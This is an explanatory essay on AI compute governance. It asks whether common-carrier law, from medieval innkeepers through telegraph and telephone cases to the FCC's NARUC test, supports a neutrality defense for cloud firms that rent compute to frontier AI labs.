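# Common-carrier and neutral-infrastructure norms as a defense for compute providers

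## What is the neutrality defense?

The neutrality defense is the claim that a supplier is not responsible for its customers' conduct, because it serves everyone without judging what they do with the service. A telephone company connects swindlers' calls like everyone else's, and few people blame it for the fraud. Telephone companies and railways are *common carriers*, which means the law requires them to carry messages or goods for anyone who asks and pays, on reasonable and equal terms. Firms that supply computing power to developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also run a general-purpose service and let customers decide how to use it. But no law requires them to serve anyone, and their largest customers are a handful of well-known companies. It is an open question how far the defense applies to them.

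### Who rents compute to whom

*Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centers, that companies use to train and run AI models. Training builds a model out of data; running it produces answers for users. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2026) describes compute as a critical input to both, which a developer can rent through the cloud or install on its own premises. Training a new model from scratch takes the most compute because it often uses a great many chips at once for a long time. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the data centers behind advanced models hold tens of thousands of chips, and that the upfront cost of such a data center is a large part of why AI developers so often rent.

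A *compute provider* is a firm that rents out compute. The best known are the large general-purpose clouds, or *hyperscalers*, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. Smaller companies that specialise in renting out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the computation in AI, are called *neoclouds*. The Uptime Institute (2025) ranks CoreWeave as the largest of them. SpaceX is a newer entrant, having bought the AI company xAI in February 2026. Its AI segment lost roughly $6.4 billion the previous year, but according to Fortune (2026), renting out compute could let SpaceX profit even if its own model, Grok, never catches up with its rivals.

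A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Some compute providers also train their own models, including Google and SpaceX, which rent compute to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues define compute providers broadly enough to include companies that supply only their own AI teams, so that a lab cannot avoid a rule by calling its use internal. The neutrality defense does not work for a company that supplies itself, because it can hardly claim that somebody else made the decisions.

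The main subject here is firms that rent out compute, with chipmakers included for comparison. Nvidia mostly sells its chips, and The Information reported in May 2026 that Google plans to sell some of its own for use in customers' data centers. A seller's involvement largely ends on delivery. A firm that rents out chips houses, powers and repairs them for as long as the customer uses them, and it can stop. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity that includes about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, and that the agreement can be terminated on 90 days' notice after the first three months. A provider that learns of misuse during the rental has to decide whether to keep taking the customer's money, whereas a seller may learn of it only after the harm is done.

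### The argument and its four grounds

In its strongest form the defense, applied to compute, goes like this:

1. A compute provider rents a general-purpose service to any lawful customer on the same terms, whatever the customer means to do with it.
2. The customer alone decides which models to train, how to test them and whether to release them.
3. A supplier that serves all lawful customers alike, and takes no part in their decisions, is not answerable for the harm that those decisions cause.
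4. So a compute provider is not answerable for the harm that a frontier lab causes with rented compute.

"Answerable" can mean legally liable or morally to blame, and the argument might succeed for one and fail for the other. Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims that anyone can check against a provider's conduct. The argument's moral force depends on premise 3, which even-handedness alone does not support. A man who lends his car to any friend who asks, including those who are visibly drunk, treats his friends alike, but that does not make the lending more acceptable. Defenders of neutral suppliers therefore need to explain why serving everyone is acceptable, and they have four possible explanations.

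One form of the defense is *compulsion*, in which the provider argues that it was legally required to serve the customer. A telephone company, for example, did not choose the swindler as a customer and could not lawfully have turned him away. Where it is true, this is the most complete defense of the four, but it does not work for a firm that was free to refuse.

Another is *ignorance*, the claim that the supplier cannot know how its service is used. A carrier of sealed parcels, for example, does not see inside them. This argument works only if the supplier really does not know and has not arranged its ignorance for its own convenience.

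A supplier that appeals to *standing* can admit that it knows what the customer is doing. It argues that a private company has no authority to judge lawful customers, which is the job of legislatures and courts.

The argument from *public benefit* is that open access has better consequences than screening. Some customers will do harm, but on this view society would be worse off if the owners of basic infrastructure decided who may use it. The strength of the argument depends on how much harm the worst customer could do.

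A provider can lose one of these grounds and keep the rest, but some of them are in tension. Cloud companies publish acceptable use policies, which are contract terms listing the uses they forbid. A provider that pleads ignorance has some trouble explaining how it enforces those terms. A provider that does enforce them claims some of the authority it disclaims when it argues that it lacks standing.

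The grounds also differ in what they would establish. Someone who offers a *justification* claims to have acted rightly; someone who offers an *excuse* admits that the act was wrong or harmful and denies being to blame for it. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, starts from an everyday accusation, "Why did you hit him?" To answer that the man was strangling you is to justify the blow. To answer that he had needled you all afternoon until you lost your temper is to excuse it. (Gardner sets apart a further reply, that a new medicine left you with no idea what you were doing. No compute provider has much use for that one.)

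Public benefit, if it holds, is a justification, meaning that the provider was right to stay open to customers. Standing is mostly a justification too, since the provider claims that it was right to show restraint. Ignorance can only be an excuse. Compulsion can be either, because a firm that obeys a good law acts rightly, while a firm that gives in to a threat has at most an excuse. The difference matters for an ongoing service because a provider with a justification may continue, while one excused by ignorance loses that excuse once it finds out and needs another reason to keep supplying the service. Excuses can also fail as the harm becomes more serious. Gardner notes that for most of its history English law did not allow duress as a defence to murder.

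### Three senses of "neutral"

Premise 1 conflates two meanings of neutrality, and a third is often left implicit. *Equal terms* means the supplier does not favour one customer over another in access, price or quality. *Use-blindness* means it does not ask what customers do with the service, or does not act on the answer. *Having no stake in the outcome* means it gains nothing from one customer's success over another's, or from its customers' success at other people's expense. A firm can have any of these without the others. For example, a landlord who charges every tenant the same rent but forbids dogs offers equal terms without being use-blind.

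Compute providers do not offer all customers equal terms, and they have a stake in some customers' business. According to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, the large clouds hand out credits and negotiate private discounts for customers who commit to spending a given amount, so prices differ between customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to renting large amounts of Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium, and The Information reported in May 2026 that both have multibillion-dollar investment and infrastructure deals with Amazon.

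The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a stricter account of neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he was writing about states' neutrality between their citizens' ideas of the good life. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) sets out the details. For Raz, a person is neutral between parties only if she can affect their fortunes, helps or hinders them equally, and acts as she does because the effect is equal. Raz calls this *principled* neutrality. If the effect is equal but she acted for some other reason, her neutrality is a *by-product*. A company that sells to all labs because they all pay is at best neutral in the by-product sense.

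Raz also denied that acting neutrally is the same as acting fairly. He borrowed an example from Alan Montefiore, in which two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. The father knows that the older and stronger child will win whether he stays out of it or helps both equally. Either course is neutral, but the younger child has reason to complain of both. Similarly, a compute provider that charges every lab the same price per chip leaves the richest lab ahead.

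Whether an act helps or hinders depends on the baseline it is measured against. Raz imagined a war between Somalia and Ethiopia in which Uruguay has no ties to either side but could supply something that only one of them lacks. If withholding it hinders that side, neutrality requires Uruguay to start supplying it, yet most people would call starting deliveries mid-war a breach of neutrality. Raz concluded that there are always rival baselines and no rational way to choose between them. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline is whatever help the parties could reasonably expect. Iwasa objects that expectations vary with people's assumptions. That objection is fair for wars but less so for written contracts, because a lab with a signed agreement knows what capacity to expect. On Sadurski's test, a provider that cuts off that lab has hindered it, whereas one that turns away a lab it has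 never dealt with may not have.

Under Raz's definition, neutrality also depends on which parties are being compared. A provider that serves two rival labs on equal terms comes close to neutrality between them. It is not neutral between a lab and the people whom the lab's models might injure, because it is paid to help the lab and does nothing comparable for those people. The neutrality defense concerns harm to third parties, so the second comparison is the relevant one, and treating customers equally does not make the provider neutral in that comparison.

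### What providers themselves have claimed

The fullest statement of neutrality comes from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack and speeds up their delivery. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, published in August 2022, Prince and Starzak compared its security services to a telephone company that does not cut off subscribers for saying awful things, and to a fire department that responds to a fire whatever the householder's morals. They argued that Cloudflare lacked standing to judge, because it did not have the "political legitimacy" to decide what stays online. They also argued that neutrality benefits the public, since after Cloudflare dropped two notorious sites, authoritarian governments pressed it to drop human rights groups too, often quoting its own words back to it. But they applied these arguments only to security and core internet services, and accepted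 an obligation to restrict content that Cloudflare hosts itself. A compute provider runs the customer's work on its own machines, which looks much more like hosting under Cloudflare's own division.

Companies that do rent out compute have relied more on claiming not to know what their customers do, and they have claimed this only in part. CRN's *Amazon*, a trade-press report of December 2010, quotes AWS as saying that it rents on a self-service basis and "does not pre-screen its customers", though they must follow its terms. Answering criticism of its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or what they run on other companies' clouds. That disclaimer does not cover Microsoft's own cloud, where its acceptable use policy binds every customer.

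Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), later told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not read customers' content in such an investigation. Microsoft nevertheless found enough evidence in its own business records to end some services to one military customer. Smith credited the press with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself, so the company's ignorance was partly real. But he conceded that Microsoft was not compelled to provide its services when he wrote, "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer".

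Nvidia's version of the defense is that it treats buyers equally. "We allocate fairly," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors during a chip shortage, as Robison (2024) reported. In April 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that Nvidia fills orders first in, first out, apart from adjustments when a buyer's data center is not ready, and never sells to the highest bidder. He also said Nvidia does not pick winners among the AI labs it invests in, because that is "not our job". Huang was declining to judge which company would succeed, not which might do harm, so his argument differs from the standing ground, though it sounds similar. Nvidia is also not disinterested, because even if it backs labs even-handedly, its investments give it a stake in all of them. Patel cited reports of up to $30 billion invested in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, and Huang said that the neoclouds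 CoreWeave, Nscale and Nebius would not be what they are, or would not exist, without Nvidia's support.

Elon Musk has taken both sides on neutrality for SpaceX. In May 2026 he wrote that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that this condition was not in the formal press release. Whatever its legal force, the condition is the opposite of use-blindness. In a July post reported by the Miami Herald, Musk promised never to cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly, and pointed out that SpaceX launches rivals' satellites without charging them extra or imposing unfair terms.

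None of these statements contains the full four-step argument. Cloudflare comes closest, but renting out compute is not its main business. Microsoft and SpaceX do rent out compute, but they openly reserve the power to judge what customers do. An outsider can use the argument to defend providers that supply frontier labs, but the providers mostly don't make it themselves.

Heim and colleagues argue for the opposite position, that compute providers should have "legal obligations and ethical responsibilities" in AI development and deployment, including helping to oversee their customers. Their technical analysis is most relevant to the ignorance ground. Providers already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use these to distinguish a large training run from the everyday running of a model, and to measure how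 much compute the training took. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, providers could not tell what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A provider may therefore know that a lab is building a frontier model without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

The fact that a firm could monitor its customers does not show that it should. Heim and colleagues cite as precedents banks, which must verify customers' identities and act against illicit flows of money, and airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. Airlines are awkward for the neutrality defense because they carry the general public and still screen passengers. But they screen because the law requires it, so the precedent supports creating a legal duty for compute providers better than it supports blaming them when no such duty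 exists.

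## What did common carriers give and get?

Early common carriage meant more liability for the carrier, as *Bargaining for Free Speech* (Candeub, 2020) notes. The relief from liability that the neutrality defense relies on came later, and it came for messages rather than goods. The case law is therefore more complicated than the trade people often describe, in which the carrier serves everyone and, in exchange, the law does not blame it for what they do. Candeub calls this a "regulatory bargain": government offers a dominant network firm relief from liability and other privileges, and the firm serves everyone without discrimination. (Candeub, a law professor, had been co-counsel in suits against Twitter over its duty not to discriminate.)

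### The duty to serve

The usual authority for the duty is *Lane v Sir Robert Cotton and Sir Thomas Frankland*, a lawsuit over stolen mail that the Court of King's Bench decided in 1701. Lane had handed in a letter to Worcester at the London post office, where someone opened it and took the eight Exchequer bills, a kind of government credit note, that he had enclosed. He sued the two postmasters general and lost by three judges to one. Chief Justice John Holt, who dissented, explained why some tradesmen may not turn customers away. He argued that a traveller can sue a smith who refuses to shoe his horse, because the smith "has made profession of a trade which is for the public good" (reprinted in Wyman 1920, *Cases on Public Service Companies*, a law-school casebook). Holt thought the same of an innkeeper with a free room and a carrier with space for the packet.

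So the classic statement of the duty is a remark in a dissent, though Holt's dissents carried unusual weight. *Hutchins v. Brackett*, an 1850 New Hampshire case, repeats Lord Campbell's story that the postmasters won but then paid the whole debt anyway because the threat of an appeal alarmed them. Holt had precedent for his remark. In 1683 the same court had allowed a customer to sue a common carrier between London and Lymington for refusing a pack, although the customer had offered to pay and the carrier had room.

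A carrier had to serve only customers who paid, and only when it had room, but within those limits the duty could be expensive. In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Becklenberg* (1905), an Illinois circuit court held that a city express company could not refuse a shipper's goods because all its teamsters would strike if it accepted them. The company also could not refuse because many other carriers were available, since they might refuse for the same reason. A firm under that rule can truthfully say it had no choice, even when serving the customer might shut down its business.

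### Why innkeepers and carriers?

Medieval and early modern judges seldom explained why these trades carried the duty and most others did not. Lawyers have offered competing reasons ever since. The choice among them matters when comparing a new business with a carrier, because the strength of the comparison depends on the reason for the duty.

Monopoly has had the most support as the reason for the duty. The clearest early statement is *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810), which Wyman also reprints. The London Dock Company had the only warehouses in the port where importers could lawfully store certain wines before paying duty on them, and it claimed the right to charge whatever it liked. Lord Ellenborough agreed that an owner may normally set his own price, but said that one with a monopoly on something the public has to use must "as an equivalent perform the duty attached to it on reasonable terms".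 He added that the company might be free of this restriction if the Crown licensed enough other warehouses to give importers a real choice. On this view, a business owes the duty in return for its monopoly, and only while the monopoly lasts.

The U.S. Supreme Court built on the same idea in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which the owners of a Chicago grain warehouse challenged a state law that capped their charges. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen large grain warehouses and agreed on prices each year. The Court upheld the cap, citing the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale's principle that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. It compared the warehouses to ferries, common carriers, bakers, millers and innkeepers, whose charges governments had long regulated. An owner could leave the business, but had to accept public control while he stayed in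 it.

*Munn* concerned prices, and it left open which other businesses the principle covered. Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that the public had no more interest in buildings that store grain than in buildings where families live (*Munn v. Illinois*). Later events partly bore him out. *Common Carriage to Expert Regulator* (Yoo, 2014) notes that the phrase "affected with a public interest" caused trouble over housing, banking, fire insurance, textiles and ice. In 1934, in a case about milk prices, the Supreme Court gave up looking for a boundary and held that there was "no closed class or category" of such businesses. After that, the phrase meant little more than that a legislature had a good reason to regulate. A court cannot use it to decide whether a business that no legislature has regulated owes the public anything.

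Yoo, writing for the Cato Institute, calls monopoly power the most important traditional rationale for regulating common carriers. This rationale fits some of the history poorly, as Bogen (1996) details in *The Innkeeper's Tale*. English judges who conferred about inns in 1624 worried that there were too many. Many crafts in small medieval towns had only one or two practitioners, who did not always have a duty to serve. No early court gave monopoly as its reason for imposing that duty. Bogen suspects that American lawyers around 1900, including Wyman, read monopoly back into the old cases because they wanted a basis for regulating the trusts of their day. Monopoly therefore explains the duties of dock companies and grain warehouses much better than those of innkeepers.

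The state granted some monopolies in something like a real bargain. Massachusetts gave the Springfield Aqueduct Company power to take springs and land, with compensation, to supply the town with water. A mill owner objected that nothing in the charter required the company to supply everyone. In *Lumbard v. Stearns* (1849), the state's highest court replied that the company had taken on public duties by accepting the charter, and that supplying some houses while refusing others would be a plain abuse of it. That reasoning applies to a firm that has received such powers, whereas a business that built its premises on ordinary commercial terms has made no comparable promise.

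Another rationale is the customer's dependence on the provider. Chief Justice Comegys of Delaware explained in 1886 that travellers must have food and shelter, usually do not know the innkeeper, and have no option but to trust him with their property. He used this reliance to justify the innkeeper's strict liability for guests' belongings, and he described the duty to receive all guests as one of the obligations that come with the trade. His reasoning applies less well to a company whose lawyers negotiate a supply contract over several months than to a traveller who needs a room that night.

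Holt's reason, that the smith had professed a public trade, became the theory of *holding out*, under which anyone who offers a service to the public at large has undertaken to serve the public at large. The judges of the 1620s had applied a version of it. Putting up a sign and lodging travellers made someone a common innkeeper, and taking down the sign did not end the duty if he went on taking guests. Bogen finds the theory circular. An invitation to ask for a room is not a promise to provide one, and Roman innkeepers, who also served the public, were free to turn people away. He is right that holding out does not explain why the courts first imposed the duty, but it still works as a test for who has it, and modern law still uses versions of it to decide who counts as a common carrier.

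Bogen's alternative is the most awkward for the neutrality defense, because he thinks the duty to serve grew out of liability. In 1345 a London lodger named William Beaubek told the mayor's court that a strongbox had disappeared from his locked room. He argued that every innkeeper must answer for goods placed in his control, and won. The king's courts took up the principle in 1367. Innkeepers then looked for ways to avoid liability, and an obvious way was to admit only guests who agreed to bear the risk themselves. In *White's Case* (1558), an innkeeper had told a traveller that the inn was full, but the traveller had insisted on squeezing in with the other guests. The court held that the traveller must bear the loss of his goods, but added that he could sue if the reason for refusing him was false. After that, an innkeeper with a free room could no longer require guests to waive his liability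 before admitting them.

The evidence for this account is thinner than the story suggests. Judges first disagreed about the duty in 1460, in a case about a man hired to go to Rome for a papal document, and for the next century they mentioned it only in passing while deciding other questions. Bogen concedes that the key sentence of *White's Case* can be read two ways, but his comparison with Roman law does not depend on it. Justinian's *Digest*, a sixth-century collection of Roman law, defends the innkeeper's strict liability on the ground that he could choose whom to admit, and so whether to take the risk, a freedom that compute providers also have.

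### Answerable for the goods

Carriers of goods were subject to a similar rule. In *Coggs v. Bernard* (1703), a man had agreed to move some casks of brandy from one cellar to another and carelessly spilled much of it. He was unpaid and was not a common carrier, but Holt used the case to set out what different kinds of people owe when they look after someone else's property. A common carrier had to make good every loss except those caused by acts of God or the king's enemies, even if a crowd that nobody could have resisted had robbed him. Holt reasoned that customers had to trust carriers, and that a dishonest carrier could conspire with thieves so secretly that the customer would never prove it.

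Later courts described the carrier as an insurer of the goods. In *Forward v. Pittard* (1785), a carrier had to pay for a load of hops destroyed by fire, although he had not been negligent. American courts adopted the same rule. In *Elliott v. Rossell* (1813), about a cargo of ashes bound for Montreal, the New York Supreme Court treated it as long settled and refused to distinguish between carriers by land and by water. *Shaw v. Berry*, a Maine case of 1850, quotes a treatise under which a carrier was liable even for goods lost to an armed mob, while an innkeeper might not be.

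Like the ignorance ground, Holt's reasoning concerns what one party cannot see, but here that party is the customer. The carrier could see what happened on the road and the customer could not, so the law put the loss on the carrier without requiring anyone to prove what he had known or done. A firm that cites carriers as precedent for an excuse based on ignorance has to account for a rule that made the carrier's knowledge irrelevant, to his disadvantage.

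A federal appeals court described the exchange in similar terms in a 1976 mobile radio case that Candeub quotes. It said the carrier bore a special burden of care "in exchange for the privilege of soliciting the public's business". On this account, extra liability was part of what the carrier gave. Nineteenth-century courts let carriers limit their liability in various ways but still held them to a higher standard than other businesses.

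All this liability was to the customer who had entrusted the goods, whereas the neutrality defense is about harm to strangers. A carrier could owe its customer the full value of a lost chest but owe nothing to a person the contents later injured, though dangerous cargo has its own rules. Innkeeping was the trade in which English judges first debated a duty to serve the public, and the law had by then already made innkeepers responsible for their customers' conduct. Bogen describes twelfth- and thirteenth-century laws that made hosts answer for the foreigners they lodged, and the Statute of Winchester of 1285 made people who took in lodgers outside the city answer for the lodgers' crimes.

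### Relief for messages

An early form of the relief appears in the prevailing opinions in *Lane v. Cotton*. Justice Gould said he had first favoured Lane but changed his mind. He reasoned that the post office existed to carry letters quickly and did not guarantee their security, since letters pass from hand to hand and are hard to protect. He counted anything sent by post as a letter, so Lane did not make the office the insurer of eight Exchequer bills by putting them in an envelope.

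The telegraph raised the question again for private companies. In 1887 Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, sent his agent in Kansas a coded message in which the word "bay" meant that Primrose had bought wool. The word arrived as "buy", so the agent bought wool. Primrose claimed losses of more than $20,000. Western Union's form limited its liability to the price of the telegram, $1.15, unless the sender paid 50% more to have the message repeated back. In *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894) the Supreme Court enforced the limit. It held that telegraph companies must serve all customers alike but "are not common carriers" and do not have a carrier's liabilities. Unlike a carrier, who can see a bale of wool and estimate its value, a telegraph clerk cannot tell what depends on a coded word.

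Under *Primrose*, Western Union had a duty to serve but not an insurer's liability. The Court excused it from that liability because of the nature of messages, whereas the popular account treats the lighter liability as a reward for serving everyone. The case concerned a customer's loss from the company's own mistake. It did not decide what a telegraph company owes to someone harmed by a correctly transmitted message.

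The standard American statement of how defamation law treats carriers is section 612 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners. It gives a public utility with a duty to transmit messages a privilege to transmit them, even if it knows that a message is false and defamatory. The utility loses this privilege only if the sender has no privilege to send the message and the agent who transmits it knows or has reason to know that. A former employer answering a request for a reference, for instance, often has a privilege, and a telegraph clerk can seldom tell when a sender lacks one.

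Telephone companies had even stronger protection from liability. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), a subscriber used the company's equipment to play recorded messages that defamed Anderson to anyone who called. The company learned of the messages and left the line connected, but New York's highest court dismissed the claim against it. Judge Gabrielli, concurring, thought the company had not published anything because its role was passive, like that of any firm that leases equipment. He argued that nobody would hold IBM liable for a libel a customer typed on a leased typewriter, or Xerox for one copied on a leased machine, even if the firm had notice.

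This is probably the most useful carrier case for a compute provider, which also leases machines and learns things about what customers do with them. Gabrielli's reasoning does not need a duty to serve, since nothing obliged IBM to lease anyone a typewriter. The reasoning is limited, though, because the question was whether the telephone company had *published* the libel, and most wrongs other than defamation do not require publication. The typewriter was also in the customer's office, where IBM did not run it and could not easily stop it.

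New York extended the relief from liability to a service with no duty to serve in *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), after an impostor used accounts in a teenager's name to send offensive messages. The court compared an email provider to a telephone company, which nobody wants or expects to police what its subscribers say to each other. In *Common Carrier Status as Quid Pro Quo for § 230(c)(1) Immunity* (The Volokh Conspiracy), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses the case and sorts communications businesses into publishers, distributors and conduits. Publishers such as newspapers choose what they print and are fully liable for it. Distributors such as bookshops choose their stock freely, but can be liable if they keep selling a book after learning that it contains a libel. Conduits such as telephone companies generally may not choose what they carry, and are not liable for it.

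Volokh's scheme describes liability for speech, and it simplifies the law somewhat. Section 612 leaves telegraph companies with some liability, and *Lunney* gave a conduit's protection to a business that could choose what to carry. The scheme is still a useful analogy for compute providers. A provider that picks its customers and writes its own rules looks more like a bookshop than a telephone company. Under the rule for bookshops, it could plead ignorance only until someone told it about a particular misuse.

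### Who decided what was lawful?

The duty to serve never covered every purpose. In a 1499 lecture to English lawyers, John Grene said an innkeeper could refuse a felon or an enemy of the king. Later American cases let an innkeeper refuse a room to a card sharp who meant to use it for gaming. The argument in such cases was mostly about whether the innkeeper had reasonable grounds for suspicion, which left him some discretion.

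Telephone companies had less discretion to refuse service. *People v. Brophy* (1942) concerned a California man who supplied horse-racing information by telephone, and the authorities suspected that his customers included bookmakers. The appeal court held that a telephone company may not refuse its lines because it believes the information will help someone break the law. A railway likewise could not turn away passengers because of what its crew thought they would do when they arrived. The court wrote that utilities and common carriers are "not the censors of public or private morals". This is the standing ground, that the company had no authority to judge.

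In 1961, Congress gave law enforcement part of the job of identifying unlawful uses of telephone lines, in a provision on gambling, 18 U.S.C. 1084(d). If a federal, state or local agency notifies a telephone company in writing that a line is being used, or will be used, to send or receive gambling information unlawfully, the company must refuse or disconnect the service after reasonable notice to the subscriber. Nobody can recover damages from the company for complying. The subscriber may ask a court or other competent tribunal to restore the line. In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), California's Supreme Court required more of the police. Before service could be cut off, they had to persuade an impartial tribunal that there was probable cause to think the telephone was being used illegally.

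These rules let a telephone company avoid judging its subscribers without leaving bookmakers connected indefinitely. The company could wait for an official to order a disconnection, and it was protected from a suit by the subscriber when it obeyed. If no official has that power over a supplier's customers and the supplier also declines to judge them, there may be nobody who does.

*Carlin Communications v. Mountain States Telephone* (1987) shows that even a telephone company kept some discretion. Carlin sold recorded adult messages over the company's lines in Arizona. After a county prosecutor threatened to charge the telephone company, it cut Carlin off, then adopted a policy of excluding all adult entertainment from its recorded-message network. A federal appeals court ruled that the disconnection was unconstitutional because the state had forced it, but that the policy was lawful because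 the company had chosen it. The court thought a company carrying recorded messages to the public resembled a small radio station more than a common carrier. A firm can therefore be a common carrier for ordinary calls and still choose its customers for another service on the same network. By the same reasoning, a cloud company cannot excuse its deals with frontier labs by pointing out that it rents small servers to almost anyone with a credit card.

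### What a neutral provider would have to match

| Business | What it gave up | What it received | What it still answered for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inns and carriers of goods | Choice of customers, within capacity; freedom to charge unreasonable prices | Reasonable payment and the right to hold property until the customer paid | Customers' goods, usually without proof of fault |
| Chartered utilities | Choice of customers; control over prices | A franchise, often a monopoly, sometimes power to take land | Breach of the duties in the charter |
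| Telegraph companies | Choice of customers | A limit on damages for errors; a privilege for defamatory messages | Defamation, if the sender had no privilege and the agent had reason to know it |
| Telephone companies | Choice of customers for ordinary calls | Protection from suits over subscribers' defamation, and over disconnections on official notice of gambling | Failure to disconnect after such a notice; unlawful refusals |
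| Email services (*Lunney*) | Nothing | The telephone company's protection against defamation claims | Their own statements |

A compute provider that wants the carrier's excuse in full would first have to give up its choice of customers. It would have to publish its terms and accept any lawful customer who met them, including a rival of its own AI business. A policy of serving everyone is not enough if the firm can change it when a customer becomes inconvenient, as the express company in Chicago wanted to do. SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic falls far short of this standard, because it has a 90-day exit and Musk claims the right to take the compute back.

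The provider would also need an outside authority to decide which uses are unlawful, and it would have to cut off service when that authority told it to. Gambling was already a crime when Congress wrote the notice rule, so the police knew which uses to look for. Training a dangerous model may not be illegal at the time, in which case an official would have no violation to cite in a notice. The provider could still decline to judge the use, but it could not claim to be leaving that judgment to someone else.

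The provider does not need a duty to serve if it claims only the protection that the email company and the typewriter lessor had. It would have to show that it was passive and had no part in what the customer did. That is easier for a firm that rents out standard machines by the hour than for one that designs a data center around a single lab's training run.

Finally, the carrier was liable for the goods in its keeping, even without proof that it had been careless. A frontier lab's trained model can sit on a provider's machines for months, and a thief who copied it could use it in ways the lab would never have allowed. A carrier of goods would have owed the lab the value of whatever the thief took. A provider that wants to be treated like a carrier should be prepared to accept the same liability.

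## Does the law treat compute providers as neutral carriers?

No American statute makes compute providers common carriers, but a firm can become a carrier by behaving like one. Under the test American courts use, renting out a single GPU on published terms comes fairly close to common carriage, while building a data center for one lab does not. Statutes in the United States and the European Union also protect online services from some claims over what their customers do, without requiring them to serve anyone. Compute providers probably have some of this protection, but the statutes were written for publishing and storing information and may not cover harm done by a dangerous AI model.

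### The test for a carrier

The usual test for common-carrier status comes from *NARUC I* and *NARUC II*, two 1976 decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Both arose from lawsuits that an association of state utility regulators (NARUC) brought against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Communications Act circularly defines a common carrier as someone engaged "as a common carrier for hire", so Judge Wilkey, who wrote both decisions, turned to the common law.

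*NARUC I* is the mobile radio case that Candeub quotes on the carrier's burden of care. The FCC had set aside radio frequencies for a new kind of business that would run taxi-style dispatch systems for other firms. It wanted to exempt these operators from carrier regulation, and the state regulators objected. According to Wilkey (1976), in *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission*, a common carrier is one that "undertakes to carry for all people indifferently". A firm can meet this condition because the law requires it to serve everyone, or because it does so in practice. It fails if it makes "individualized decisions, in particular cases, whether and on what terms to deal".

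The FCC's rules did not require the dispatch operators to serve anyone. No operators existed yet, so Wilkey had to guess how they would behave. He expected them to sign medium- to long-term contracts with a stable set of clients, and to choose new clients whose methods and busy periods fit well with those of existing ones. He concluded that such firms were not common carriers, but he left room for a new challenge if they turned out to serve everyone who asked. He also rejected the idea that the FCC could grant or deny common-carrier status to suit its policies, because the status depends on what a firm does.

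Under this test, a carrier can still offer a specialised service that few people could use, turn away business of a kind it does not normally accept, and refuse customers when it is full.

The second case concerned cable television companies, which the FCC had ordered to lease out some of their capacity. In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission*, Wilkey (1976) added a requirement the FCC had devised for communications carriers: their customers must "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing". He found that cable companies would mostly be acting as carriers when they leased capacity for two-way messages, even though they were not carriers in their television business.

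The FCC's rules required the cable companies to lease this capacity first come, first served, set a schedule of rates and keep a public record of requests. The companies also had to prohibit gambling and obscenity, and they could charge non-commercial customers less. Wilkey did not treat the prohibitions as a bar to carrier status, and he thought the lower rates made the business more public. A compute provider's list of forbidden uses therefore does not rule out carrier status, as long as the same list applies to everyone.

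### How computing stayed outside common carriage

In the early 1960s, computers were so expensive that many users shared one machine, often over telephone lines. Some computer scientists expected computing to become a utility, as electricity and the telephone had. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, suggested this in a 1961 lecture at MIT.

The FCC considered this question in its first Computer Inquiry, which began in 1966. In its final decision, in 1971, it left data processing unregulated because it thought the business was competitive and did not need carrier rules. It was more worried that telephone companies could use their monopoly profits to undercut independent computing firms, so it required the larger telephone companies to sell data processing through separate companies. A 1956 antitrust settlement, which Wilkey mentions in *NARUC I*, already confined AT&T, the largest,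 to common-carrier communications and incidental services.

A second inquiry, in 1980, separated "basic" service, such as telephone service, from "enhanced" service, which meant computer processing offered over telephone lines. Congress adopted the distinction in 1996 under new names, as the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). A *telecommunications service* transmits the user's chosen information between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content", and its provider is a common carrier. An *information service* offers a capability such as storing, transforming, processing or retrieving information, and the FCC may not regulate its provider as a common carrier.

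The Sixth Circuit held in January 2025 that broadband companies offer an information service, because they let customers retrieve information stored elsewhere, and that the FCC therefore could not treat them as common carriers. The FCC had classed internet access as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed itself in 2018 and reversed itself again in 2024. Another appeals court had upheld the first two decisions by deferring to the agency's reading of the statute. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute for itself.

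An undisputed passage in the ruling matters more for compute providers. The FCC had argued that broadband was only a conduit and that the real information services were the businesses at the other end of the line, including those offering "cloud computing, and machine learning capabilities". The Sixth Circuit replied that everyone agreed those businesses provided information services. The outcome did not depend on this remark, but the statute's wording supports it. Training turns a vast collection of text into the numbers that make up a model, which is very different from transmission "without change".

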